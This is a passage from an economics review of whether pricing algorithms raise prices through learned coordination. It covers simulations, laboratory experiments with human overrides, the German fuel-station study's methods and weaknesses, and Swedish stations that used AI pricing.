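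The simulations support this account. When the programs always repriced separately, profits were close to the competitive level. In a simplified version with two prices, Conjeaud and colleagues let the programs reprice together for 100,000 rounds, then made them reprice separately. The programs alternated between high and low prices before the change. Afterward, they failed to return to the high price together and ended up charging the low one most of the time.

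Irregular timing made little difference to programs that saw the rival's current price. Their profit gain remained very high even at q = 0, which fits Klein's finding that programs can coordinate when they take turns setting prices. Unless they often repriced together, programs that saw only the rival's average price earned barely more than programs that priced at random.

Conjeaud and colleagues ran each of these settings only ten times, so the size of the differences in profit is less certain than their existence. Their evidence for punishment is weaker, because programs could probably pass their test without punishing price cuts. They forced price cuts and checked whether trained programs responded in a recognisably different way from untrained ones. The pairs of programs studied by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would probably pass, since they returned to their old prices in about 5 rounds,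 compared with 14 for pairs with random tables. Yet those researchers found no punishment scheme in them.

Old information does not seem to be enough to bring prices down if sellers still reprice together. Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, varied how old a rival's price was when a program saw it (one or four rounds) and how often the programs could reprice (every round or every third round). In all 16 versions of the market, each run 60 times, consumers were worse off than they would have been at the competitive price. There was no clear sign that slow information changes the effect of slow repricing, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out such a change. The programs trained for only 150,000 rounds, and in most runs prices were still changing late in the test, so incomplete learning may explain part of the harm to consumers.

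In real markets, pricing software that can look up a competitor's price at any moment deserves the most concern. The coordination seen in simulations largely disappears when sellers see only average competitor prices, or none, and each reprices when its own stock or costs change.

### People who can refuse or override the software

In all these simulations, a program sets each firm's prices. Real firms delegate pricing to different degrees. Normann and colleagues cite work by Huelden and co-authors on a large e-commerce firm whose algorithms set prices by default, though employees can overwrite them. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner describe hotel software that only recommends room prices to a manager.

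Normann and colleagues tested both arrangements in the laboratory with 300 participants. Two sellers with no costs chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper one if its price was at most 4. The monopoly price was therefore 4, and prices of 0, 1 and 2 were competitive. After each round, the game had a 95 percent chance of continuing. Participants played five games, with partners randomly reassigned for each.

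One hundred participants set every price themselves. Another hundred could hand all their pricing decisions to a program at the start of each game. The remaining hundred could ask for the program's recommendations and could ignore them. The program was the one trained on six prices. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the last round. After a price cut, it charges 1 until both sellers have charged 1, then goes back to 4. Participants knew how well the program had performed in an earlier experiment, and they had practised against it.

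Between 45 and 86 percent of participants adopted the program, depending on the game and the arrangement. Adoption was higher when they could override it and declined as they gained experience. In the first game, the average market price (the lower of the two prices) was 3.16 with full delegation, compared with 2.52 among people who set prices themselves. By the last game, people without the program had learned to coordinate and reached 3.12, compared with about 2.7 with full delegation and 2.2 with recommendations. By then, access to a program that coordinates perfectly with itself had made the market more competitive.

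With full delegation, coordination suffered when participants declined to adopt the program. The price was always 4 when both sellers used it, but after the first game both did so in only about a quarter of markets. In about a third of the markets where only one seller had adopted, the other exploited the program's predictability by repeatedly charging 3 to take all the customers for one round, then 1 to end the punishment. Ignoring the small discount for the second round, this earned 180 + 30 = 210 over two rounds, less than the 240 from staying at 4. The adopter lost much more, earning about 21 per round, compared with 90 for adopters in other mixed markets, and many participants stopped adopting. Normann and colleagues attribute the undercutting to a wish to beat the other player.

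Participants who received recommendations often overrode them. Between 32 and 43 percent charged more than the recommended price of 1 during a punishment. This prolonged the punishment, because the program recommends 4 again only after both sellers have charged 1. When the program did recommend 4, participants followed it in only 50 to 79 percent of cases.

The experiment is convincing evidence that people can undo the coordination that programs learn with each other. It is less certain whether software would lower prices in real markets. Two people choosing among six prices coordinate easily, as the participants without the program did, so the program had little room to improve on their results. A pricing manager also has more reason than a laboratory participant to prefer profit over beating a stranger.

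Many online sellers use software that sets prices by rules people choose. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) studied whether the software's design influences which rules people choose. Their online experiment paired 966 participants. Each participant built a rule on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers, specifying a starting price and how to respond after winning or losing the last sale. The two rules then competed for 50 rounds, taking turns to change their prices. Prices could range from 2, the competitive benchmark, to 10, the monopoly price, and the cheaper seller made the only sale in each round. Each pair played five games, and participants could change their rules between games.

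The researchers varied what participants saw next to the dashboard. Some received a warning that price wars reduce long-run profit. Others could consult a language model chatbot, choose from a menu of three ready-made rules, or adopt a suggested rule with one click. The suggested rule was tit-for-tat with a starting price of 10.

| What participants saw | Average market price | Price against a seller with the plain dashboard |
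|---|---|---|
| Plain dashboard | 3.43 | 3.23 |
| Chatbot | 3.52 | 3.18 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 3.56 |
| Warning and chatbot | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| Warning and menu of rules | 4.26 | 3.53 |
| Warning and one-click rule | 5.28 | 3.86 |

The warning alone raised the average price by 0.70. The chatbot alone had no significant effect, and adding it to the warning made no difference. The one-click rule had by far the largest effect, raising prices from 18 to 41 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. About 40 percent of the rules in that group were of the tit-for-tat type, compared with 8 percent among participants with the plain dashboard. Higher starting prices accounted for much of the increase in every group that received the warning.

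Unlike the laboratory participants, these participants did not undo the coordination, probably partly because they could not intervene during the 50 rounds. Nobody could abandon a rule in anger after losing a few sales. Sellers who use commercial repricers can usually edit their rules at any time.

Hillenbrand and colleagues also ran the rules from the first game against rules from the plain dashboard (last column of the table). Prices were still higher for every group that had seen the warning, but the effect of the one-click rule shrank from 1.85 to 0.63. Most of its effect therefore depended on both sellers receiving the same suggestion, as they would if they bought their software from the same company.

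## German fuel stations: did pricing software raise margins?

Assad, Clark and colleagues were the first to measure how competition changes when real sellers widely adopt pricing software. Friberg calls their study a notable exception in a very limited empirical literature. They conclude that fuel stations earned higher margins after adopting software, by about 15 percent on average in the published version. They had to infer from prices alone which stations had adopted it, then separate its effect from everything else that changed at those stations.

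### Detailed prices, but no record of software

German fuel stations must report every price change within a minute to the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority. It has collected these reports from about 14,750 stations since December 2013 and passes them on to price-comparison apps and websites, where competitors can also see them.

Assad, Clark and colleagues used the reports from January 2016 to December 2018, which cover 16,027 stations. They concentrated on E5, the most widely sold petrol. They calculated each station's margin by averaging its weekday price between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m., then subtracting taxes and the wholesale price at the nearest of eight refinery and storage areas. The average margin was 8.3 cents per litre.

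The reports contain no sales volumes, so this average weights quiet and busy hours equally. The Bundeskartellamt's *Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe (MTS-K) Jahresbericht 2018* (2019) notes that drivers who fill up at cheap times pay less than such averages suggest, and it puts the typical price swing at a single station at about 10 cents within a day. A station could therefore shift its measured margin by a cent just by changing the hours at which it was expensive, without earning more per litre sold.

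A bigger problem is that nobody recorded which stations used pricing software or when they started, and software companies keep their customer lists secret. In December 2017 the trade magazine *Tankstop* reported that German stations had been able to buy software from the Danish company a2i Systems since that summer. But a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. Harrington (2024), however, writes that its software "was widely adopted" there. Another supplier, Kalibrate, has had contracts with at least two German fuel brands. The researchers therefore had to infer from price data which stations had adopted software.

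### How the researchers dated adoption

The four-step method tests for an abrupt and lasting change in how a station sets prices, called a structural break. The January 2021 draft relied on three markers of software use: how often a station changes its price, the average size of those changes, and how many minutes it takes to react when its nearest rival changes price.

1. Calculate each marker for every station and week.
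2. Pick a week, say the first week of May 2017, and compare the marker's average level before and after it, allowing for changes in the price of crude oil. The result is an F-statistic, which is high when the difference is large relative to the marker's normal variation from week to week.
3. Repeat this for every week except those in the first and last 15 percent of the period. The week with the highest F-statistic is the station's most likely break date for that marker. The highest of about 109 tests will often be large by chance, so it must exceed 8.68 to count as significant, whereas a single test would need only about 3.9.
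4. Class the station as an adopter if the break dates of at least two markers lie within four weeks of each other, and take the average of those dates as its adoption date.

For example, if a station began to change its price more often in the week of 8 May 2017 and to react faster in the week of 29 May, the method would class it as an adopter from mid-May. If its reaction time had not changed until October, the method would class it as a non-adopter, unless the size of its price changes had also shifted close to either the 8 May change or the October one.

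The rule identified 3,323 stations, 21 percent of the total. More than half of the adoption dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017, around the time *Tankstop* gave for the software's arrival. Stations with a break in the number of price changes showed a substantial increase, from about six a day to nine. Changes in the other markers were modest. Average reaction time fell from just over an hour to 54 minutes, which is still slow for software that suppliers advertise as reacting rapidly and continuously, and the average price change grew from 2.7 to 2.9 cents.

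A significant break in a single marker is almost no evidence of software, because nearly every station has one. Of the 13,022 stations tested for a break in the number of price changes, 99 percent had one. The classification therefore depends on two breaks occurring close together, and some will do so by coincidence. If a station's break dates for two markers were unrelated and equally likely to fall in any of the 109 weeks, they would be within four weeks of each other about 8 percent of the time. For the number and size of price changes, the pair behind most classifications, the actual share was about 19 percent. That is well above chance, but it suggests that more than a third of the stations this pair identified could be coincidences.

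### The effect on margins

In the January 2021 draft, a plain difference-in-differences comparison of adopters and non-adopters put the effect on the average margin at zero, to the nearest tenth of a cent.

Assad, Clark and colleagues do not trust this comparison because adopters were not typical stations. Even before adoption, they were in more densely populated areas and had slightly more competitors. The comparison does account for lasting differences like these, so they cannot hide a real effect by themselves. A real effect would be hidden only if stations adopted when their margins were about to fall anyway, for instance because a competitor was opening nearby. The researchers also suggest that better-managed stations were more likely to adopt, but good management would be more likely to make the software look better than it is.

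They therefore used decisions at brand headquarters as an instrument. Headquarters can make adoption cheaper for their stations by paying for equipment or training staff, and they presumably do not decide this on the basis of conditions at any one station. The researchers could not observe these decisions either. As a substitute, they used the share of a brand's other stations that the dating method had already classed as adopters. (About 11 percent of stations belong to no brand, so they drop out.)

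When this share rises by 10 percentage points, a station's own probability of adoption rises by 6.5 points. Suppose the share grows by 20 points more at one brand than at another, so that the probability of adoption rises by 13 points more at the first brand's stations. If their average margin also rises by about 0.1 cents per litre more, the effect is 0.1 divided by 0.13, or roughly 0.8 cents per litre for each station that adopts.

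The actual estimate was also 0.8 cents, or about 9 percent of the average margin, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.2 cents. The pump price rose by 0.6 cents a litre, which adds 30 cents to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

The estimate changed as the researchers revised their method. Clark and Ershov summarise the version the journal accepted, which dropped the size of price changes as a marker and added how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil prices and to local weather.

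| Version | Markers | Maximum gap between breaks | Share classed as adopters | Increase in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 draft | Number and size of price changes, reaction time | 8 weeks | about 30% | 9% |
| January 2021 draft | Same three | 4 weeks | 21% | 9% |
| Accepted version | Number of price changes, reaction time, response to oil prices, response to weather | 4 weeks | about 20% | about 15% |

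The new markers are probably an improvement. The researchers had acknowledged that software could make price changes either larger or smaller, so the average size of price changes was a poor sign of adoption. Many of the breaks in that marker also dated from 2016, before the software is thought to have become widespread, and more than 40 percent of these early breaks were at stations of the two largest brands, Aral and Shell. The estimate is positive in all three versions, which is mildly reassuring, but they all use the same prices and the same kind of instrument, so they would share any flaw in either.

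The researchers also tried an instrument that does not depend on brands, the availability of fast and reliable broadband. Pricing software runs on remote servers, so stations should be more likely to adopt it where such broadband is available. With this instrument, they found in the January 2021 draft that adoption raised margins by 5.1 cents, about 60 percent of the average margin.

Assad, Clark and colleagues describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but an effect six times as large is hard to believe. The estimate is probably so large because broadband has little influence on adoption. Having a 10-megabit connection available, for example, raised the probability of adoption by only 2 percentage points. The calculation divides by that small number, so if margins grew by 0.1 cents more in areas with better internet, for whatever reason, the estimated effect would be about 5 cents.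 The result gives weak support for a positive effect and no useful information about its size.

### Stations in the wrong group

The dating method must have put some stations in the wrong group. A station might change its pricing because it has a new manager or because a competitor has adopted pricing software. Other stations may have bought the software before 2016, in which case the data would contain no break.

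The researchers checked whether reactions to a competitor were a common source of error. If they were, neighbouring stations should usually appear to adopt together. Among nearly 1,300 postcodes with exactly two stations, 390 had only one adopter throughout the period, and only about 30 had two stations that appeared to adopt in the same month. Leaving out those postcodes did not change the results.

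They also tried other definitions of adoption. For stations with at least one competitor in the same postcode, the main estimate was 0.9 cents. It stayed at 0.9 when they required the two breaks to fall within two weeks and when they required breaks in both petrol and diesel prices. It fell to 0.5 when they used only the number and size of price changes.

The researchers say their estimates understate the true effect because their method misses some adopters. This is correct for a simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters, but an estimate that uses an instrument can overstate the effect instead. Suppose that software raises a station's margin by 2 cents and nothing else changes. At brand X, 120 of 200 stations adopt the software, and at brand Y, 80 of 800 do. The dating method misses 40 percent of the true adopters and wrongly includes 10 percent of the other stations. It therefore classes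 200 stations as adopters, but only 120 of them have the software.

- In the plain comparison, the 200 supposed adopters gain 1.2 cents on average, because only 120 of them gained the 2 cents. The other 800 stations gain 0.2 cents, because they include 80 missed adopters. The difference is 1 cent, half the true effect.
- With the brand instrument, the average margin rises by 1.2 cents at brand X and 0.2 cents at brand Y, again a difference of 1 cent. The method classes 40 percent of brand X's stations as adopters and 15 percent of brand Y's. Dividing 1 cent by the 25-point difference gives 4 cents, twice the true effect. With the correct shares, 60 and 10 percent, the answer would be 2 cents.

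Random errors of this kind therefore shrink the plain estimate and inflate the instrument estimate. When the method gets the total number of adopters right, as it does here, the true effect is the square root of the product of the two estimates, √(1 × 4) = 2. In the German data, the plain estimate was below 0.05 cents and the instrument estimate was 0.8 cents. If misclassification alone explained the gap, the true effect would be at most about √(0.05 × 0.8), or 0.2 cents. The effect could be larger if stations adopted when their margins were about to fall, as the researchers' argument requires, but even then 0.8 cents is not a safe lower bound.

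### Other changes at the same brands

The brand instrument is valid only if headquarters did nothing else that raised margins while their stations were adopting the software. In the example where two brands' adoption shares moved 20 points apart, an extra 0.1 cents per litre at one brand was enough to produce the whole estimate. A new supply contract or loyalty scheme could easily have an effect of that size.

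In 2015 Shell began to guarantee its loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, and studies of the guarantee found that average petrol prices rose soon afterwards. To check whether the guarantee explained their result, Assad, Clark and colleagues removed every postcode with a Shell station, and the estimate stayed at 0.9 cents. In a separate check, they removed Aral's stations, because Aral appeared to adopt unusually early, and the estimate fell to 0.6 cents. When they left out the 2016 data, the estimate rose to 1.9 cents, which they attribute to margins taking time to rise after adoption. These checks make it unlikely that Shell or Aral alone explains the result, but they cannot rule out changes at other brands.

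Brands also change how their stations set prices without necessarily buying new software. According to the Bundeskartellamt, Aral's stations added a daily price increase at around 10 a.m. starting on 30 March 2019. Shell, Esso and Total followed on 2 April, and Jet a day later. The Bundeskartellamt adds that several earlier changes in the daily pattern had also started at Aral. The extra increase changes how often a station reprices and perhaps also the average size of its price changes, so the dating method could misclassify it as software adoption.

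This is a particular problem because the instrument is built from the same inferred breaks as the adoption dates. If a headquarters introduces a new daily pattern, many of its stations may show breaks at about the same time. Each would then be classified as an adopter, and the share of adopters among the brand's other stations would rise too. The instrument would predict "adoption" very well even if nobody had bought any software, and any effect of the new pattern on margins would look like an effect of software. The researchers leave each station out of its own brand's share, which removes that station's own errors but not the errors it shares with the rest of the brand.

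The gradual spread of adoption is evidence against a brand-wide cause such as a new policy from headquarters, which would normally reach all of a brand's stations within days. None of the five largest brands had more than 40 percent of its stations classed as adopters by the end of 2018, and their shares grew at different rates. But a low share does not rule out a brand-wide cause, because the method would detect only some of the affected stations. It classes a station as an adopter only if the station's largest breaks in two markers happen to fall close together.

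Assad, Clark and colleagues also ran a placebo test, in which they replaced the adoption share of a station's own brand with that of another brand in the same market. The other brand's share did not predict whether the station adopted the software, so the instrument reflects something specific to each brand. But the test does not rule out other brand-specific changes, such as a new loyalty scheme or daily price pattern. It also could not have detected an effect on margins, because its estimate was minus 55 cents per litre with a standard error of 331 cents.

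Local supply problems could also bias the estimate. In the second half of 2018, petrol prices in southern Germany rose far above those in the north, and in extreme cases postcode areas differed by about 20 cents per litre. According to the Bundeskartellamt, the industry attributed this to low water on the Rhine and a refinery fire in Bavaria, which had disrupted transport and supply. Using regional wholesale prices to calculate margins should remove much of this effect. Any remainder would bias the estimate if the brands with the most adopters had more of their stations in the south, and none of the checks in the January 2021 draft excludes those months.

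Overall, the evidence makes it plausible that margins rose, but the size of the increase is much less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

No replication or reanalysis of the German result appears to have been published by late 2026. One would be feasible, since the station prices are public. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) also comes with data and code for dating adoption from structural breaks. Other researchers could test whether different markers give the same dates, or compare the dates with known changes in each brand's daily price pattern, but they would still have to guess which stations had the software. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of pricing software at fuel stations, mainly to find out whether competitors use the same product. If the census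 also recorded when each station started using the software, researchers would not need to infer the dates. Friberg had such dates for Sweden, but only for a handful of stations.

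## German fuel stations: did the software learn to coordinate?

If pricing software did raise margins at German fuel stations, it could have done so in several ways. Assad, Clark and colleagues conclude that the programs learned to coordinate. They could not observe this directly, so in their January 2021 draft they examined where margins rose, how soon they rose, and how stations reacted to each other's price changes.

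### Where margins rose

Coordination takes at least two sellers, so a station without nearby competitors should gain nothing from it. The researchers treated each five-digit postcode as a market. Adoption raised the average margin by 0.9 cents per litre at stations with a competitor in the same postcode. In the 2,094 postcodes with only one station, the estimated increase was 0.3 cents and was not statistically significant.

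The gap between the two estimates is 0.6 cents with a standard error of about 0.5, so it could easily be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for lone stations runs from about −0.7 to 1.3 cents, which includes the other estimate of 0.9. In the accepted version, Clark and Ershov report a much stronger effect at stations with competitors, but their summary gives no figures for this comparison. Postcodes also show only roughly which stations compete. About 94 percent of all German stations are within 5 km of another one, so more than half of the "lone" stations must have a competitor that close. If some of them coordinate with stations across a postcode boundary, the comparison will understate the difference between the two groups.

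The comparison of postcodes with exactly two stations is more informative.

| Stations that adopted by the end of 2018 | Number of postcodes | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 780 | (baseline) | |
| One | 390 | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both | about 100 | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

Where both stations adopted the software, the margin rose by 38 percent and the pump price by 4 cents a litre, or 2 euros for a 50-litre tank. In the journal version, Assad, Clark and colleagues find that margins in markets with two or three stations also rise only if every station adopts. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40 percent, but the figure is 30 percent in the announcement of a talk by Ershov at MSI (2024), a marketing research institute.

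The estimate of 3.2 cents depends on a small number of postcodes, and their stations were not a random selection. If neighbouring stations had adopted independently, about 68 of these postcodes would have had two adopters. The actual number was about 100, so some shared cause may have pushed neighbours to adopt. For example, a third station closing just across the postcode boundary could both encourage adoption and raise margins.

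To deal with this, the researchers again used the brands' adoption shares as an instrument. For adoption by both stations, they multiplied the two brands' shares, so shares of 30 and 20 percent give 6 percent. Suppose that, for such a pair of brands, both stations have adopted in 6 more of every 100 postcodes than for other pairs. Margins across all of the pair's postcodes would then need to be only 0.2 cents higher on average to produce an estimate of 3.2 cents. An unrelated change at the two brands could easily raise margins by that much.

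Errors in dating adoption also matter more here, because a postcode is correctly labelled a double adoption only if the method is right about both stations. If six in ten supposed adopters really had the software, and the errors were unrelated, both stations would have had it in only about 36 of the 100 postcodes.

### How soon margins rose

The researchers estimated the effect of double adoption separately by the time since both stations had adopted the software. They did the same for the chance that a station follows its rival's price cut within five minutes.

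| Time since both stations adopted | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | Change in chance of following a price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | +6 percentage points |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 | +8 percentage points |
| More than 12 months | +3.9 | +23 percentage points |

Only the last margin estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers therefore describe a delay of about a year and see it as a sign that the programs were learning. They argue that programs that simply failed to compete would have raised margins at once. But the first two estimates are also positive, so a steady rise in margins from the start fits the estimates just as well.

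The supply problems in southern Germany could also account for part of the 3.9 cents. Adoption was concentrated in mid-2017, so much of the evidence on what happened after a year comes from the second half of 2018, when those problems occurred.

Even a real delay would not show that the programs learned from scratch at the stations. The researchers point out that profits in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues barely changed for the first 500,000 rounds, which would take at least a year if each round lasted a few minutes. But German stations changed their prices only about nine times a day after the break that marks adoption, or about 3,300 times a year. After 3,300 rounds, a program with the settings of the main simulation would still pick 99 percent of its prices at random, and would have updated each of its 3,375 table entries less than once on average.

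A program that makes a decision every five minutes, usually leaving the price alone, would go through more rounds, about 105,000 a year. But if it started with no prior learning, it would still be picking two prices in three at random at the end of the year, so it would change its price well over a hundred times a day. No station owner would put up with that, and the average of nine changes a day shows that it did not happen.

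According to Clark and Ershov, suppliers' promotional materials describe programs that train on historical data before they set live prices. This saves time, but programs that trained separately would still need years to adapt to each other at nine price changes a day. The uncorrected profit estimates that Asker and colleagues describe could raise prices sooner, after about 17 months (4,600 rounds at this rate). However, the programs in their study kept no record of rivals' prices, so they could not have responded to a price cut.

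People also take time to coordinate. The vitamin cartels of the 1990s, which the study itself cites, needed several years to raise their prices. Station managers who use fixed matching rules might likewise need a year to notice that price cuts no longer win them customers.

### How stations reacted to each other

Over the whole period after both stations adopted the software, each became 18 percentage points more likely to follow the other's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to follow an increase. The station that was usually more expensive also seemed to stop undercutting its rival. In postcodes without adopters, such undercutting happens on about three days a month. Assad, Clark and colleagues conclude that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

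Some of this result comes from how the researchers identified adopters. Two of their three signs of adoption were faster reactions to a rival and more frequent price changes. Stations with these signs will more often follow a price cut within five minutes, whatever the cause. This alone would not explain why they do not also follow increases more often. But the large German brands tend to raise prices at set hours, so most of the additional price changes are probably cuts.

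The undercutting estimates also suggest that the method overstates effects. They show undercutting falling by 13 percentage points overall and by 21 points after a year, but its average rate without adopters was only about 10 percent. Unless these postcodes started with far more undercutting than others, the true fall must have been smaller. The 3.9-cent estimate for the same period comes from the same few postcodes and the same kind of instrument, so it may also be too high.

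The faster responses, if they are real, could come from a program that does not learn. Clark and Ershov compare them both to punishment strategies and to price matching, and a person can write a price-matching rule in one line. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that fast automated rules can hold prices at collusive levels without the usual collusive strategies. Petrol prices rose soon after Shell introduced its price guarantee, so fixed rules are a plausible cause of higher margins, but the quick rise also makes a year's delay harder to explain.

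### What a common provider would gain from high prices

Some competitors may have bought the same software. A software company earns money from selling programs rather than petrol, and Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, asks how this affects the prices it designs its programs to set.

Suppose that demand varies in the two-firm market from Friberg's review. In quiet hours each firm sells 9 units, minus two for every krona of its own price, plus one for every krona of its rival's. In busy hours the 9 becomes 15. Both kinds of hour are equally common, so average demand is the same as before. A firm without software cannot tell the hours apart and charges one price all the time. If neither firm has software, both charge 4 kronor and earn 32 on average.

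| Design of the software | Price in quiet hours | Price in busy hours | Firm's profit if both have the software | Firm's profit if only its rival has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm designs its own | 3.00 | 5.00 | 34.00 | 32.00 |
| Provider's most profitable design | 2.50 | 5.50 | 34.25 | 32.00 |
| Monopoly prices | 4.50 | 7.50 | 38.25 | 40.50 |

A firm will pay at most the difference between the last two columns for the software. Monopoly prices would maximize the two firms' combined profit, but each firm would earn more by letting its rival buy the software and undercutting it with a price of 4.50 throughout, so neither would buy a program that set monopoly prices. The provider therefore keeps the average price at 4 kronor and makes prices vary more with demand, which a firm without the software cannot exploit. The larger price swings leave consumers worse off, even though the average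 price is unchanged.

The outcome changes if each firm adopts only on condition that the other does too. The alternative to buying is then that neither firm has the software and each earns 32. Firms would pay up to 6.25 for a program that charges monopoly prices, so the provider would design one. In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, Harrington (2024) extends the model to many firms and turns this difference into a test. If the average price of adopters rises as more firms adopt, the firms coordinated their decisions to adopt. If they decided independently, the average should stay the same. (A defendant in a lawsuit over hotels' use of a data analytics company hired Harrington after the work had begun.)

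Harrington considers the German study a proof of concept for this test and says that it found the predicted rise. Taken literally, that finding would mean that competing stations or their brands had made adoption conditional on each other. Assad, Clark and colleagues know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or the software companies. Harrington also notes that the test does not apply to markets with two firms, because coordinated adoption there means that both adopt, so the adoption rate cannot vary. Three-station markets would be a better test, but only if the stations had bought from the same provider, which nobody has established.

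Programs that learned to coordinate on their own would produce the same rise, so the test cannot distinguish them from a cartel run by the provider. Harrington appears to favor the cartel explanation for the German case, since the same article says that high prices from learning algorithms have "not yet been documented in actual markets".

Later theory gives more reason to think that a shared provider could affect prices. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington argues that a provider may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level, even without its customers' knowledge. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, by Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, finds that prices move together more closely when a provider can use information about one seller's demand to set another's price. In the German postcodes with two adopters,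 the average daily gap between the two stations' prices did not change. However, a daily average doesn't show whether prices moved together from hour to hour, so it is weak evidence on whether a shared provider mattered.

### How well each explanation fits

Better demand prediction fits some of the German results. In the first row of the pricing example, software that distinguishes quiet hours from busy ones raises a firm's profit from 32 to 34 but leaves its average price at 4. The German margins also weight all hours equally, so lone stations could have earned more from better predictions without any change in their measured margin. There are signs that the software helped them, since their highest prices fell by 1.2 cents after adoption and their lowest margins rose by 1.3 cents.

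| Explanation | No clear rise at lone stations | No rise when one of two adopts | Large rise when both adopt | Rise takes about a year | Faster responses to cuts but not increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned coordination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if trained beforehand and quick to adapt | Yes |
| Fixed rules that match cuts | Yes | Predicts a small rise | Yes | Only if managers adapt slowly | Yes |
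| Common provider | Yes | Yes | Only if adoption is coordinated, in the basic model | Only if the provider changes its design later | No prediction |
| Better demand prediction | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Better prediction cannot by itself explain why margins rose so much when both stations adopted the software, but it could do so indirectly by making coordination easier. However, Harrington's 2022 review of the theory reports that better forecasts can also make coordination harder, because a firm can use them to identify when a price cut would be most profitable.

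Fixed rules fit the German evidence nearly as well as learned coordination does. The main difficulty with fixed rules is that one station with fast software should already raise prices a little. When only one firm reacted instantly in the earlier example from Friberg's market, the average margin rose by about 4 percent, which would be 0.4 cents at a German station. The confidence interval for postcodes with one adopter extends to 0.8 cents, so the data cannot rule out a 0.4-cent increase.

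Even if fixed matching rules kept margins high, the stations were still coordinating, because each kept its price up expecting the other to match a cut. The German results are therefore better evidence that the stations coordinated than that their software learned to do so.

### The unknown software

Friberg objects that the German programs may have followed fixed rules, and the researchers cannot rule this out. They do not know which software any station used, whether neighbours used the same product, or whether managers left all pricing decisions to it. The supplier Kalibrate began to distinguish rule-based from algorithmic pricing on its website only in mid-2017. Kantify, a Belgian supplier, advertised that its software avoids price wars, something a programmer could achieve with a simple instruction.

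The best-documented product comes from a2i, the Danish company that denies ever having been active in Germany. Its software uses a neural network to predict results, probably sales or profit, from data including weather, traffic and competitors' prices. The published description does not mention price experiments or a model of how competitors behave. Assad, Clark and colleagues note that programs that learn only from rivals' past behaviour and set the best price for the moment cannot reach a collusive equilibrium. They think a2i's software may plan prices over a longer period, so this result may not apply to it.

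Commercial programs may also be simpler than the simulated ones. In *Managing Algorithm Development among Third Party Contractors*, Ershov and Lyons collected pricing programs from freelance programmers and from a language model. The programs were, on average, less sophisticated than Q-learning. The study does not cover fuel-pricing companies, which have more data and more reason to invest, but it makes Friberg's objection harder to dismiss.

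The German price reports could help distinguish price matching from the punishment seen in simulations. A station that matches would cut its price to its rival's new level and stay there until the rival raised its own. A station that punishes would cut its price by an amount that didn't depend on the size of the rival's first cut, and both prices would soon recover. The January 2021 draft reports only whether a station responded within five minutes, not how far it cut its price or how long the price stayed down.

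## Fuel stations in Sweden, Norway and Australia

The German study does not establish which stations had which software, or how much people could have raised margins without it. Swedish data help with the first question because the competition authority required the fuel chains to disclose their pricing software and when they switched on AI pricing. Cases from Norway and Australia, in which fuel retailers coordinated without learning algorithms, help with the second.

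### Eight Swedish stations with AI pricing

Friberg used the Swedish data to study 95-octane petrol at the four largest chains from January 2021 to August 2023. Only eight stations, all in one chain, let AI set their prices. The chain began with two stations in each of two towns in February and April 2022, and added four stations in other towns in December. Three of the first four stopped using AI before the study period ended. Friberg describes the effort as being at a test stage.

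The software changed how these stations set prices (100 öre make one krona, and about 11 öre make one euro cent).

| Average per station | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price increases per month | 13 | 119 |
| Price cuts per month | 21 | 167 |
| Median increase | 29 öre | 1 öre |
| Median cut | 12 öre | 2 öre |

This change is large enough to date without a statistical test. By contrast, the supposed adopters in Germany made only about 50 percent more price changes, which were slightly larger on average. If they had installed software like the Swedish chain's, their price changes should have become much smaller. They may have bought a different kind of product, or some of them may have bought none.

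Friberg used difference-in-differences to compare the AI stations with others in the same chain. Margins were 11 öre per litre lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 15 öre. Compared with stations in the same part of the country, margins at the four stations that started in December 2022 were almost 14 öre lower. These estimates don't depend on guessed adoption dates, but they come from very few stations. If the margin at one of the four December stations had fallen by 54 öre for an unrelated reason, such as a new competitor, that alone would produce the second result. The confidence interval therefore probably understates the true uncertainty.

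AI stations also charged relatively more in the afternoon than other stations in the chain. Friberg found no such pattern for the days of the week or month when demand is highest, although stations in a smaller chain sell 18.5 percent more on the 25th, around payday, than on the first of the month. One would expect this difference if the software is learning about demand, since it has data from about 30 afternoons for every payday.

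The afternoon pattern also makes the lower margins harder to interpret, because the estimates aren't weighted by how much petrol a station sells at each price. Suppose an AI station charges 20 öre less than a comparable station for 16 hours of the day and 7 öre more for the other 8. Its average price is 11 öre lower. But if it sells 60 percent of its petrol during the 8 expensive hours, its average margin per litre sold is only about 4 öre lower, and if it sells more than 74 percent during those hours, its margin is higher. Friberg has no hourly sales figures for the AI chain and notes that weighting by volume could raise the AI stations' margins.

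### Why the Swedish result does not refute the German one

Assad and colleagues found higher margins in small markets only where every station had adopted. No Swedish AI station faced an AI station from another chain. Two towns had a pair of AI stations, but each pair belonged to a single chain, which could set their prices jointly without any learning. The closest German comparison is therefore a postcode where only one of two stations had adopted. The estimated effect there was also slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

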